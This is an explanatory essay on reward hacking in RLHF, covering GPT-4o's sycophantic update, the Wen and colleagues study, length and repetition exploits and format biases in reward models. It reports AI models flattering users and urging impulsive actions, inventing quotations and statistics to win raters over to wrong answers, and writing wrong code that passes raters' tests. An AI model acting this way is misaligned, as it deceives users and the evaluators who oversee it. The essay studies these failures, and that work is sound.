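On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes its replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

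Neither post quotes a reply from the model. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the example of the model writing affirmations that celebrated hunger.

By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

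OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. The update changed how it used feedback, memory and recent data, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI believes the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The votes probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

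Testing each change separately could miss this. Suppose the existing rewards subtract one point for a flattering reply, and each of three changes adds 0.4. Flattery still loses 0.6 points with any one change and 0.2 with any two, but with all three it gains 0.2, and training begins to reinforce it.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* presents the user votes as the cause, which goes further than OpenAI's account. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought this was the first time OpenAI had used such votes as an additional reward, and he called it risky to include them at all. OpenAI's first post describes user votes as a regular part of training but does not say that they had previously served as a separate reward. The posts contain no reward scores and no comparison with a model trained without the votes, so the size of the votes' effect is unknown.

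Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide whether to launch tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small number of users who were given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and others worried about its changed tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

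The A/B tests are the best evidence for classifying the flattery. They suggest that users preferred the final output, at least at first, so the reward correctly tracked the kind of approval it measured. By that standard, the flattery was an unwanted rater preference. But OpenAI also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. If users enjoy some encouragement but tire of constant praise, the flattery would be an exaggerated preference by their longer-term judgment. Ratings from the same users on the first day and again after several weeks would show which description fits.

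Users were deceived if they took the praise for an honest assessment of, say, a business plan, but not if they knew it was empty and enjoyed it anyway. OpenAI's plan to give long-term satisfaction more weight would help the deceived users only if they eventually found out that the assessment was wrong.

### Wrong answers that convince

Flattery is a poor test of deception because it is hard to score as true or false. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) instead used tasks with known answers. They compared models before and after RLHF by asking people to judge whether the outputs were correct.

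The first task used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose one of two answers and argued for it, and a rater had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. Raters had ten minutes per program and could write their own tests and run the code. Wen and colleagues hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 experienced student programmers to judge the programs. They used 250 problems from each dataset. Raters did not know which model had produced an output, and they earned more for correct decisions.

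The researchers trained two question-answering policies from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. One used a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The other used a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgments of arguments about the answers. The programming policy had no learned reward model and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The researchers designed this reward to resemble their raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

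| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than chance. The last column covers only problems the models got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which problems they failed cannot explain the increase.

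These figures also show which mistakes became more common. Let A be the share of all outputs that are wrong but approved, B the share that are correct but rejected, and c the share that are correct. The error rate is A + B, and the approval rate is A + c − B. If c did not change, then

change in A = (change in error rate + change in approval) / 2

change in B = (change in error rate − change in approval) / 2

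Raters' approvals of incorrect outputs rose by about 8 points with the general reward model, 11 with the task-specific one and 14 for programs. Their rejections of correct outputs changed little, except with the task-specific reward model, where they rose by about 5 points. So in that case, raters did not simply become easier to persuade.

Lack of effort probably does not explain why raters made more errors after RLHF. They used the full three minutes per question for both models. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Most raters were affected, with 71% to 90% making more errors after RLHF, depending on the set-up.

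The original and trained question-answering models all invented evidence. The original model's inventions were sometimes irrelevant, and it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained models argued more consistently. On a question about open-access publishing, one supported the wrong answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and a rater agreed because of the "statement and statistics".

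The trained programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so raters relied more on tests. Some wrong programs passed all of a rater's three to five tests, which the policy had never seen. One such program passed only 26.8% of the dataset's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program, which had a mistake that was easier to find. Like the summarization raters who may have looked for copied sentences, these raters used a quick check that bad output could pass.

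The time limits restrict what the study shows about careful experts, but they do not explain the rise in errors, because they were the same before and after training. Hurried labels also cannot explain the result with the task-specific reward model, because the people whose judgments trained it had no time limit.

### Deceived raters and fooled reward models

A reward model makes an error when it gives a high score to an output that its raters would not score highly. Raters can also be deceived, meaning that a false belief leads them to choose an output they would reject if they knew the facts. In that case, the reward model may be predicting their choice correctly.

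| Output | Reward | Rater's first judgment | Rater's judgment after learning the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized gibberish | High | Low | Low |
| Convincing wrong answer | High | High | Low |
| Praise that the user knows is empty and enjoys | High | High | High |

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy describes it partly as tailoring responses to "exploit quirks in the human evaluators". That description covers both wrong answers and empty praise, but the two need different remedies. Telling raters the facts would change their minds about a wrong answer but not about empty praise, so for praise the developers would have to decide whether to overrule what users like.

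More comparisons from the same raters can correct a reward model that mispredicts their preferences, but they would reinforce wrong answers that the raters find convincing. Preventing that requires better judgments, for example from raters with more time, expert knowledge or tools for checking claims. Wen and colleagues point out that a developer reading a few samples may also miss the problem, because wrong answers can mislead developers too.

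In one run, a reward model can mispredict its raters' judgments and the policy can deceive its evaluators. The task-specific reward model was based on judgments from people without a time limit, who might reject arguments that convinced the hurried raters. If so, both errors occurred. Showing those arguments to raters without a time limit would reveal how much each error contributed. The two errors are easier to separate in the programming experiment, which had no learned reward model to exploit. The programs passed the tests that earned the reward, yet raters still approved more wrong programs.

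In the reverse case, from the work on Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant, Bai, Jones and colleagues gave their reward models two human-written replies to a question about how US presidential elections work. In one, the writer admitted not knowing and suggested a web search. The other was long and polished but claimed that there are 270 electors in all, when there are 538. The reward models strongly preferred the polished reply. They had learned only from comparisons of model-written text, which may explain the mistake. Their scores don't show whether the polished reply would also have deceived the crowdworkers.

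In Wen and colleagues' experiments, raters earned $3 for a correct decision about a question and $1.50 for an incorrect one, so they had a reason to look for the truth. When they approved a wrong answer, they were making a mistake by their own standard. The pay scheme therefore helps to identify deception, and "unwanted rater preference" would be a misleading label for these outputs.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than guessing. Rewarding actual correctness during training worked better. The resulting policies gave more correct outputs, and their wrong outputs misled raters far less often. This remedy requires known correct answers, which are available for QuALITY and APPS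 but not for most conversations with an assistant.

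## Length, padding and repetition

An answer can get longer by adding information, by padding (using more words to say the same thing), or by repeating sentences. Raters may welcome added information, tolerate padding and reject repetition, but a reward model that has learned to favour length can score all three highly, and repetition is the easiest to produce.

### A bias that raters share

In the editing test by Stiennon and colleagues, the reward model undervalued improvements that made a summary shorter. People preferred these edits 7.7 percentage points less often than improving edits in general, while the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model favoured them 20.2 points less often. The drop among people may only mean that the shortening edits were smaller improvements, but the reward model's much larger drop looks like an exaggerated preference for length.

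Length also accounts for part of the policy's success. Controlling for it cut the policy's advantage over human-written summaries by about 5 points, though raters still preferred the larger policy's summaries about 65% of the time. Length explains about a third of that policy's lead over a supervised model of the same size. Stiennon and colleagues treat the length effect as partly legitimate, since the best length for a summary depends on the relative importance of brevity and coverage.

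In comparisons collected for other models, the chosen response was also usually the longer one, in about 60% of the pairs in *RRM* (2024) and 58% of those in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025). This modest imbalance can have a large effect. Suppose a reward model learns only which response in a pair is longer, and the longer one wins 58% of the time. The training loss is lowest when the longer response scores higher by log(0.58/0.42), or 0.32. Although this difference is small, length alone decides which response gets the higher reward, so a policy trained on that reward can optimize only length.

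Raters chose the longer response in 58% of the pairs, so a reward model that always preferred the longer response would have an overall accuracy of 58%. Because overall accuracy can hide a length bias in this way, *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* reports accuracy separately for pairs in which raters chose the longer response and for all other pairs.

*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found a strong correlation between length and reward across 4,000 outputs scored by a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that more recent reward models still show rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.37, including models trained to have no length bias. Longer answers are sometimes better, so a positive correlation does not prove that a reward model is wrong.

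### Comparing rewards at equal length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), the most thorough study of length in RLHF, Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter policies on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of answers to general questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions, and the answer with more user votes counts as the better one. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model was prompted to write one good reply and one bad one, so no person chose between them.

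To find out how much of the reward gain came from length, they sorted outputs into buckets 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket b they compared the average reward before and after RLHF, then averaged the differences:

non-length gain = Σ (n_b / N) · ( average reward after in b − average reward before in b )

Here n_b is the number of outputs from both models in the bucket, and N is the total number of outputs. The last column below shows the result divided by the overall gain in reward.

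| Dataset | Longer response preferred | Average tokens, before and after | Share of reward gain at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100, 230 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 203, 257 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59, 94 | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from longer answers, but this estimate is shaky because few outputs from before and after training had similar lengths. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the KL penalty tripled, which kept WebGPT answers much closer to their original length. The share of the gain that did not come from longer answers was then 15.1% for WebGPT, 56.5% for Stack and 19.1% for RLCD. Stack's share may have been higher partly because its answers started near the length limit, so the policy had little room to lengthen them.

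These shares do not measure padding, because when a policy adds a useful fact that moves its answer into a longer length bucket, the calculation attributes the extra reward to length.

The reward models seem to have relied on length because they could learn little else. Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently a reward model separated the two responses in each pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs, the difference in reward stayed near zero. Most confident predictions favoured the longer response, as did the overwhelming majority of confident mistakes. A larger reward model, with 13 billion parameters, was only slightly more accurate.

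The reinforcement learning algorithm does not lengthen answers by itself. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model only on harmlessness comparisons, reward and length correlated at about −0.3, and training against that model did not make answers longer. They suggest that a short reply, such as a refusal, is often harmless. The outputs eventually started to "look strange", which suggests that this reward had other flaws.

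### Rewarding length and nothing else

Singhal and colleagues then discarded the learned reward and trained policies on length alone:

reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

The target L was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward peaks at the target and falls on either side, so it does not encourage unlimited length. A comparison method sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. The table gives each method's win rate against the starting model, with its average length in tokens in brackets.

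| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Policies trained on the length reward did about as well as those trained on the reward models. Language models rated the answers in place of people, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these simulated raters may be biased towards length. That bias cannot fully explain the result, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight answers was longer on average than an answer from the length-trained policy, yet was rated little or no better than the starting model's answers.

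Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition. Repetitive text would presumably move the policy further from its starting model, so a policy under the penalty may have had to reach the target length by writing more descriptively. If so, a reward for length can also produce useful content. The result reflects poorly on the reward models, which had learned from thousands of comparisons but barely outperformed a word count. It is weaker evidence of what people would think of the answers, since the win rates didn't use human ratings.

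### Remedies that failed

Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to the reinforcement learning stage.

- Tripling the KL coefficient kept WebGPT answers to 120 tokens but left RLCD answers slightly longer than under standard training. Higher coefficients prevented the policy from learning.
- Subtracting a penalty for length worked only on RLCD. On the other datasets, the reward failed to rise during training.
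- Leaving long outputs out of the updates worked only on WebGPT, for the same reason.
- Rescaling the reward by its running average and spread worked on all the datasets, though Stack answers shrank by only 8 tokens.

In every run that worked, the answers were still longer than the starting model's and earned less reward than under standard training. Simulated raters gave them win rates of 41% to 49% against the standard policy. Either the length restrictions removed something useful or the simulated raters shared the reward model's bias.

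Changes to the reward model had more mixed effects. One method balanced the data by discarding comparisons until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each difference in length. This worked very well on Stack, where the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09 and the policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model. Simulated raters preferred these answers to the standard policy's 57% of the time. This is the study's best evidence that much of the added length was unnecessary.

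The same method failed elsewhere. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model predicted raters' choices only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, even though length no longer predicted which response was better. Singhal and colleagues think a few easy examples may dominate what the model learns.

Another method added pairs in which an answer to the prompt beat an answer to a different prompt. It lowered the correlation between length and reward on all the datasets without reducing accuracy. But the resulting policies still wrote 256 tokens on Stack, and on RLCD their answers grew to 112 tokens, longer than under standard training. Training only on the comparisons that were hard for an earlier reward model left correlations of 0.67 on WebGPT and 0.57 on RLCD and did not improve the policies.

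### What the longer answers contained

The sample answers in *A Long Way to Go* mix useful additions with padding. When asked which mixture a magnet can separate, the model answered paper cups and plastic cups before RLHF. After RLHF, it correctly answered iron nails and aluminium nails and explained why the other options were wrong. The explanation contains mistakes, but a rater would have good reason to prefer the longer answer.

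Another user asks why adults don't roll out of bed. The original answer is one sentence about muscle memory. The longer version repeats that point and adds some new ones that explain little: there may be safety concerns "such as falling out of bed", some people choose to stay still, and some medical conditions cause movement at night. It concludes that staying in bed is mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

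Longer outputs can also contain more errors. The Stack policy gave instructions for Android when asked how to detect an unplugged power cord on a Symbian phone. It then added a forum-style "Edit" note, followed by a line of code that doesn't address the question.

Several of the Stack answers stop mid-sentence. Singhal and colleagues say the Stack policy tended to write without limit, even after they doubled the maximum length used in the original code. They also sampled with a setting that discourages repeated tokens, which may have hidden any tendency to loop. The samples are therefore better evidence of padding than of how the policies would have behaved without these restrictions.

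### Paraphrase and impressive words

Verbatim repetition is easy to detect, so a reward that penalizes it may encourage paraphrase instead. In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model without a KL penalty to write documents of thousands of words. They combined three rewards in equal parts: one from a reward model trained on human preferences about writing, one that checked the format and penalized overlapping content, and one that depended on length.

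For the length reward, a language model estimated a suitable range for each request, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a request for 3,000. Text within the range scored 1, and shorter text scored its length divided by the lower limit. A 1,500-word essay would score 0.56 on that request, and a policy could raise the score to 1 by writing every paragraph twice in different words.

In Wu and colleagues' account, the trained policy sometimes inserted slightly altered copies of earlier passages to reach the required length, despite penalties for repeated sentences and phrases. It also added unnecessary sophisticated-sounding terms because the writing reward model had a mild bias towards them. Stronger checks substantially reduced both behaviours but did not eliminate them. The account includes no sample passages or frequencies for either behaviour.

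The designers wrote the length reward as a rule, so the failure did not come from a wrong estimate of anyone's preferences. The repetition check failed because it missed the copies, and the writing reward model also failed if it did not mark them down. Text beyond the target range lost reward, so the policy had no incentive to exceed it. Copying was an easier way to reach the required length than writing something new.

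The impressive words may reflect an exaggerated preference. The people who labelled the writing data might well have liked an exact technical term where it fitted. If they also liked such terms where they were unnecessary, the reward model predicted their preferences correctly, and the preference itself was unwanted. Asking the same people to compare an ordinary passage with and without one unnecessary technical term would help to decide between these explanations.

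### A judge that favoured longer reasoning

A reward model that explains its judgments can also be biased toward length. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax that was trained with a generative judge for tasks such as creative writing. The judge compared each output with a reference answer and returned −1, 0 or 1. The developers found that such judges preferred longer outputs to concise ones that might have been better, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

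They first tried to fix the judge before training the policy, by varying the lengths and sources of its training examples, adding adversarial examples and changing its architecture. The bias often still appeared during reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that a judge can be accurate at the lengths its developers test but wrong at the lengths a policy later reaches, like the straight line fitted to short lists in the toy case.

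The developers then monitored the policy during training and immediately recalibrated the judge if outputs grew longer without improving task success or depth of reasoning. This resembles the repeated correction that the commenter on FAR AI's essay proposed, except that the developers watched for one known exploit. *MiniMax-M1* gives no sample outputs and doesn't report the size of the bias, so it is unclear whether the longer outputs contained too much reasoning, which would be an exaggerated preference, or empty text that no rater would have wanted.

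### Repetition with other causes

The same model also fell into repetitive loops during training, but the developers did not attribute the loops to the judge. They stopped any output in which 3,000 consecutive tokens each had a probability above 99%, because probabilities rise sharply once a model starts to loop. They were concerned that the loops produced large updates that could destabilize training.

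Later, when they raised the maximum output length, the ends of long outputs degenerated into garbled text. They traced this to the training algorithm. Bad outputs grew longer faster than good ones, so the pressure against bad outputs fell disproportionately on the end of the text. The garbling was therefore a training collapse that can be explained without a flaw in the judge.

*HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024), from the Korean company NAVER, also treats length and repetition as separate problems. After RLHF, the model favoured longer outputs, so the developers collected more human feedback on models that wrote too much. They suspected that repetition came from the design of language models or from language itself. To reduce it, they added a training term that lowers the probability of repeated sequences.

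The high token probabilities inside a loop cast doubt on Singhal and colleagues' suggestion that the KL penalty discourages repetition. If the starting model would also continue a loop with at least 99% probability per token, each further token can add at most −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, to the log ratio. A thousand repeated tokens would then add at most about 10 nats. With Singhal and colleagues' coefficient of 0.04, that would reduce the reward by at most about 0.4 points, less than half of what their policies gained on any dataset. The penalty for entering the loop may be larger. *MiniMax-M1* measured these probabilities in the policy under training, so the calculation depends on the starting model behaving similarly.

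### Rewards for leaving nothing out

Two papers from January 2026 describe policies that repeated themselves because the reward measured how much their outputs covered. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. Another copy of the same model, acting as a generative judge, scored how similar the prediction was in meaning to the real reply and whether it preserved all the relevant information in that reply.

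Completeness is a form of recall, so extra material need not lower it. The policy generates its reply without access to the real one, and including many possibilities raises the chance that one matches. Gandhi and colleagues observed very long replies, needless confirmation of details from the conversation, superfluous questions, alternative replies in parentheses, and word-for-word copies of recent turns. One printed example is a monologue full of tangential worries and repeated statements. Another, from a policy that reasoned before replying, is excessively polite and repeatedly affirms what the other speaker said.

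The judge's total score, out of 2, reached about 1.4 without the reasoning step and 1.8 with it, but the policies became worse at predicting real replies. The average log probability of those replies fell from −3.56 under the original model to −4.4 under the policy without reasoning and −10.2 under the policy with it. Two annotators compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones, without knowing which were real. The original model won 36.5% of its comparisons, and the policies trained with the judge won none.

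Those ratings show that, at least for these annotators, an unwanted rater preference does not explain the replies as a whole, though it could still explain individual features. People often confirm details in conversation, for example by repeating the time of an appointment, so the endless confirmations probably exaggerate a natural habit. Copying the previous speaker's whole turn is much harder to explain that way.

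In the other paper, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a generative judge as the policy. It wrote critiques of two responses and then chose the better one. Part of its reward depended on how closely its critiques matched human ones. The researchers first measured this by recall, the share of the human points that the policy also made. The policy learned to write an excessive number of critiques, and its reward rose while its benchmark performance fell.

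They then used F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the policy's own points that match a human one:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A critique earned the extra reward if F1 exceeded 0.5. Suppose a person made two points and the policy makes ten, including those two. Recall is 100%, but precision is 20% and F1 is 0.33, so making many points no longer earns the extra reward.

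In longer runs, the policy began to repeat identical critiques. Its responses became extremely long, the reward for critiques rose unreasonably, and the reward for choosing the better response fell. By then, Wang and colleagues had also added a second reward model to predict the reward where no human critique was available, and they do not separate its role from F1's.

Repetition can inflate F1 if the language model that matches points counts each copy separately. Suppose the policy makes one of the person's two points, plus three wrong ones. Precision is 25%, recall is 50%, and F1 is 0.33. If it writes the correct point four times, four of its seven points match, so precision rises to 57%, recall stays at 50%, and F1 rises to 0.53. This mechanism is a guess, but it fits Wang and colleagues' remedy, which was to instruct the matching model to check first for repeated arguments.

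The identical critiques are close to a pure adversarial input. Repeating a point earned no credit under the human reference critiques, and a reader who had understood a criticism would gain nothing from an exact copy. Comparing ratings of a critique with and without one duplicate should confirm this.

### The same tricks on a stronger judge

Gandhi and colleagues also tried their policies' tricks on Claude-4.5-Opus, a much larger model that they had not used as the training judge because of its cost and usage limits. They found all of the tricks less effective on it but give no figures.

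The result suggests that part of the high score came from errors specific to the small judge, which would be expected if the policy had found adversarial inputs. Before training, the small judge's scores had a correlation of more than 0.5 with Claude's on both of the criteria used as rewards, across 100 samples. Gandhi and colleagues took this as a reason to use the cheaper model. But the correlation on ordinary replies did not guarantee that the scores would still agree on text the policy had optimized against the small judge.

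But the stronger judge may also have overrated the text, since "less effective" does not mean ineffective. The comparison was also unequal because no policy trained against Claude. The search had selected replies that scored well on the small judge, and such replies will usually score lower on any judge whose errors differ. A policy that trained against Claude might have found other tricks. When Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simple tricks and added a reward based on length, new ones appeared.

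Some of the high scores may have been correct. A monologue that contains everything in the real reply does preserve its information, so even a perfect judge of completeness would give it full marks. In that case the criterion is at fault, and a stronger judge would not help. People could score the monologues on the same two criteria to test whether the judge made a mistake. If they also gave high marks, the judge applied the criteria correctly and the problem was in the criteria the designers chose.

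Even a clear rejection by the stronger judge would not settle the verdict. The judge might reject ten confirmations of an appointment because ten are too many, or because any confirmation is unwelcome.

### Where exaggeration turns into error

The verdict on a long answer depends on what the policy added. The table gives the most likely verdict for each kind of addition, based on what raters would probably think of a small amount of it.

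| Added text | Small amount | Large amount | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, relevant information | Welcome | Tiring | Exaggerated preference |
| Confirmation of details in a conversation | Sometimes welcome | Annoying | Exaggerated preference |
| Padding or paraphrase | Tolerated | Annoying | Adversarial input, unless raters like a little |
| Verbatim repetition | Unwelcome | Very unwelcome | Adversarial input |

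Padding is the hardest to classify because its category depends on how raters respond to it. A hurried rater may take a long answer as a sign of effort and reward it. Padding is then an exaggerated form of what the rater prefers or, if the rater never tires of it, the result of an unwanted preference. A rater who only tolerates a little padding does not favour any amount of it, so a reward model that rewards padding is wrong about that rater's preference.

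A single answer can cross from exaggerating a preference into plain error. Suppose a question has three useful points, each taking 50 words to make, and the reward model raises its score by one for every 50 words. Raters like the answer more with each useful point, up to 150 words. The policy then runs out of material and repeats itself for another 150 words, so the raters' approval falls while the reward keeps rising. An exaggerated preference produces the same pattern, but here raters would have disliked the repeated text from its first sentence.

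A curve of approval against length therefore cannot locate the boundary, because the kind of text being added changes as answers get longer. Raters would have to compare answers of equal length in which the last 50 words are new information, padding or a copy of an earlier passage. They should also compare each version with the same answer without those words. Scoring the same versions with the reward model would show whether it rewards added information or only added length. Singhal and colleagues released their reward models and policies, so for their datasets the test mainly requires new raters.

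## Markup, lists and stock openings

A policy can also raise its score by changing how an answer looks. It can put words in bold, turn a paragraph into a list, open with a cheerful "Sure", or print code-block markers. Most of these features help readers when used in the right place, and they are easier to produce than better content.

### Runs of backticks

*StackLlama*, a guide published by Hugging Face in April 2023, explains how to train Meta's LLaMA model with RLHF. Because human feedback is expensive to collect, the guide uses questions and answers from Stack Exchange, the network of sites that includes Stack Overflow. The policy reportedly learned to earn high rewards by printing runs of backticks. In the formatting language Markdown, a line of three backticks (a code fence) opens or closes a block of code.

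The backticks likely grew out of a real preference for code. Programming answers that include code tend to be better, so a reward model could learn to associate code fences with good answers and then reward fences with nothing between them. Alternatively, the reward model may have overrated long runs of punctuation for reasons unrelated to code. Scoring several versions of one answer would help distinguish these explanations.

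| Version of the answer | Reward if fences stand in for code | Reward if the error is isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Working code inside fences | Raised | Normal |
| The same code without fences | Lower | Normal |
| One empty pair of fences | Raised | Normal |
| A long run of backticks | Raised | Raised |

An answer stuffed with working code examples would exaggerate a real preference, since people who ask programming questions welcome one block of code but may tire of ten. A run of backticks is an adversarial input, because it contains no code and nobody would want even one empty code block.

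### Which formats score well

Bold text and lists are harder to judge, because readers often want them. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, first looked for format preferences in existing comparisons of answers. In about 50,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. The preferred answers were also more likely to contain bold text, lists, exclamation marks or an affirmative opening such as "Sure". GPT-4's choices in other datasets showed the same tendencies, usually more strongly. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, which the human users did not.

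These are correlations, and a better answer may just happen to contain a list. Zhang and colleagues therefore took answers that had a given format, removed it, and had seven models judge the two versions, using 200 pairs for each format. The table shows how often five of the models preferred the formatted version, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Judge or reward model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation | Link | Affirmative opening |
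|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% | 30.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% | 28.5% |

A breakdown in the paper's appendix implies 71% for GPT-4 on lists. With 200 pairs, a result within about 7 points of 50% could be chance, so ArmoRM shows no clear preference about lists or emojis. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that other researchers retrained to remove several biases, none of them about format. After retraining, its preference for bold was weaker, but its preference for lists was stronger.

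A win rate shows how often a format is preferred when answers are otherwise identical, but not how much reward it adds. A reward model that gave every bold answer a bonus of 0.001 would prefer the bold version of the same answer 100% of the time, yet a small difference in content would outweigh the bonus. GPT-4's preference for bold was sometimes strong enough to change its ranking of answers that differed in content. Two models correctly answered a question about the length of a 60-metre building's shadow, and GPT-4 preferred the more rigorous answer. When the researchers put parts of the weaker answer in bold, GPT-4 ranked it first.

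Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the unbiased result, which is too strict. A list of five countries may be easier to read with one country per line, and a reward model that predicts its raters correctly should then prefer that format. No people judged the matched pairs, so the table shows which formats these models reward but not when they are wrong to do so.

### A hundred biased comparisons

Zhang and colleagues next measured how little data it takes to create a preference for formatted answers. They started with up to 71,600 comparisons based on GPT-4's scores and deleted every comparison that contained bold text or lists. They added a few pairs that differed only in format, always marking the formatted answer as better, and trained new reward models on the mixture.

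| Biased pairs added | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The smallest addition, at most about 100 pairs, turned the reward model's near indifference to lists into a clear preference. Training loss keeps falling as the gap between the rewards for the two answers in a pair widens. In the added pairs, only formatting can produce that gap, so each pair pushes the model to value formatting more. The other comparisons contain no formatted answers, so they provide no evidence against this preference. Ordinary data are messier, so the experiment shows how sensitive a reward model can be but doesn't measure how much bias a typical dataset creates.

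### From preference to habit

Selecting answers with a biased reward model made bold text and lists only modestly more common. Zhang and colleagues applied best-of-n sampling to Llama-3-8B-it, a chat model from Meta, using a reward model biased towards both formats. As n grew, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

If format alone had decided the choice, the rise should have been much larger. If each answer independently had a 42.8% chance of containing bold text, at least one of two answers would contain it 67% of the time. Either the prompt largely determines whether the model uses bold, so its answers to the same prompt look alike, or differences in content usually outweighed the formatting bonus.

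Training had a stronger effect. The researchers took a different model that rarely used bold and trained it against the same doubly biased reward model. They used both proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without reinforcement learning. In the offline version of DPO, the starting model wrote all the answers in advance, and the reward model ranked them to produce the comparisons. In the iterative version, the latest policy wrote new answers for each of three rounds.

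| Policy | Answers with bold | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |

One round of iterative DPO with 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as offline DPO with 60,000. When a policy keeps generating new answers, each increase in formatting becomes the starting point for the next.

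As with the comforting endings in Anthropic's assistants, a small reward advantage can greatly change how often a model uses bold text. PPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 79. With the initial KL coefficient of 0.01, the optimal policy would show the same increase if bold text had a reward advantage of only 0.01 × log 79, or 0.044. The actual advantage was probably larger, since training stops before reaching the optimum.

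Ordinary preference pairs seem able to produce as much formatting as deliberately biased ones. Zhang and colleagues list two policies that other groups had trained from the same starting model, using reward models without the added biased pairs. One used bold in 41.5% of its answers and lists in 48.7%. The other used bold in 7.9% and lists in 57.4%. The comparison is loose because those groups had more preference data.

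Some of these patterns are probably not degenerate output. A policy that uses lists in half its answers may be serving its readers well. Its length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark rose from 10% to 33% under iterative DPO, but the judge was GPT-4, which also tends to rate lists highly. Human ratings of the trained policies' answers, with and without their formatting, would show whether the policies overuse a format readers like or use one they don't want.

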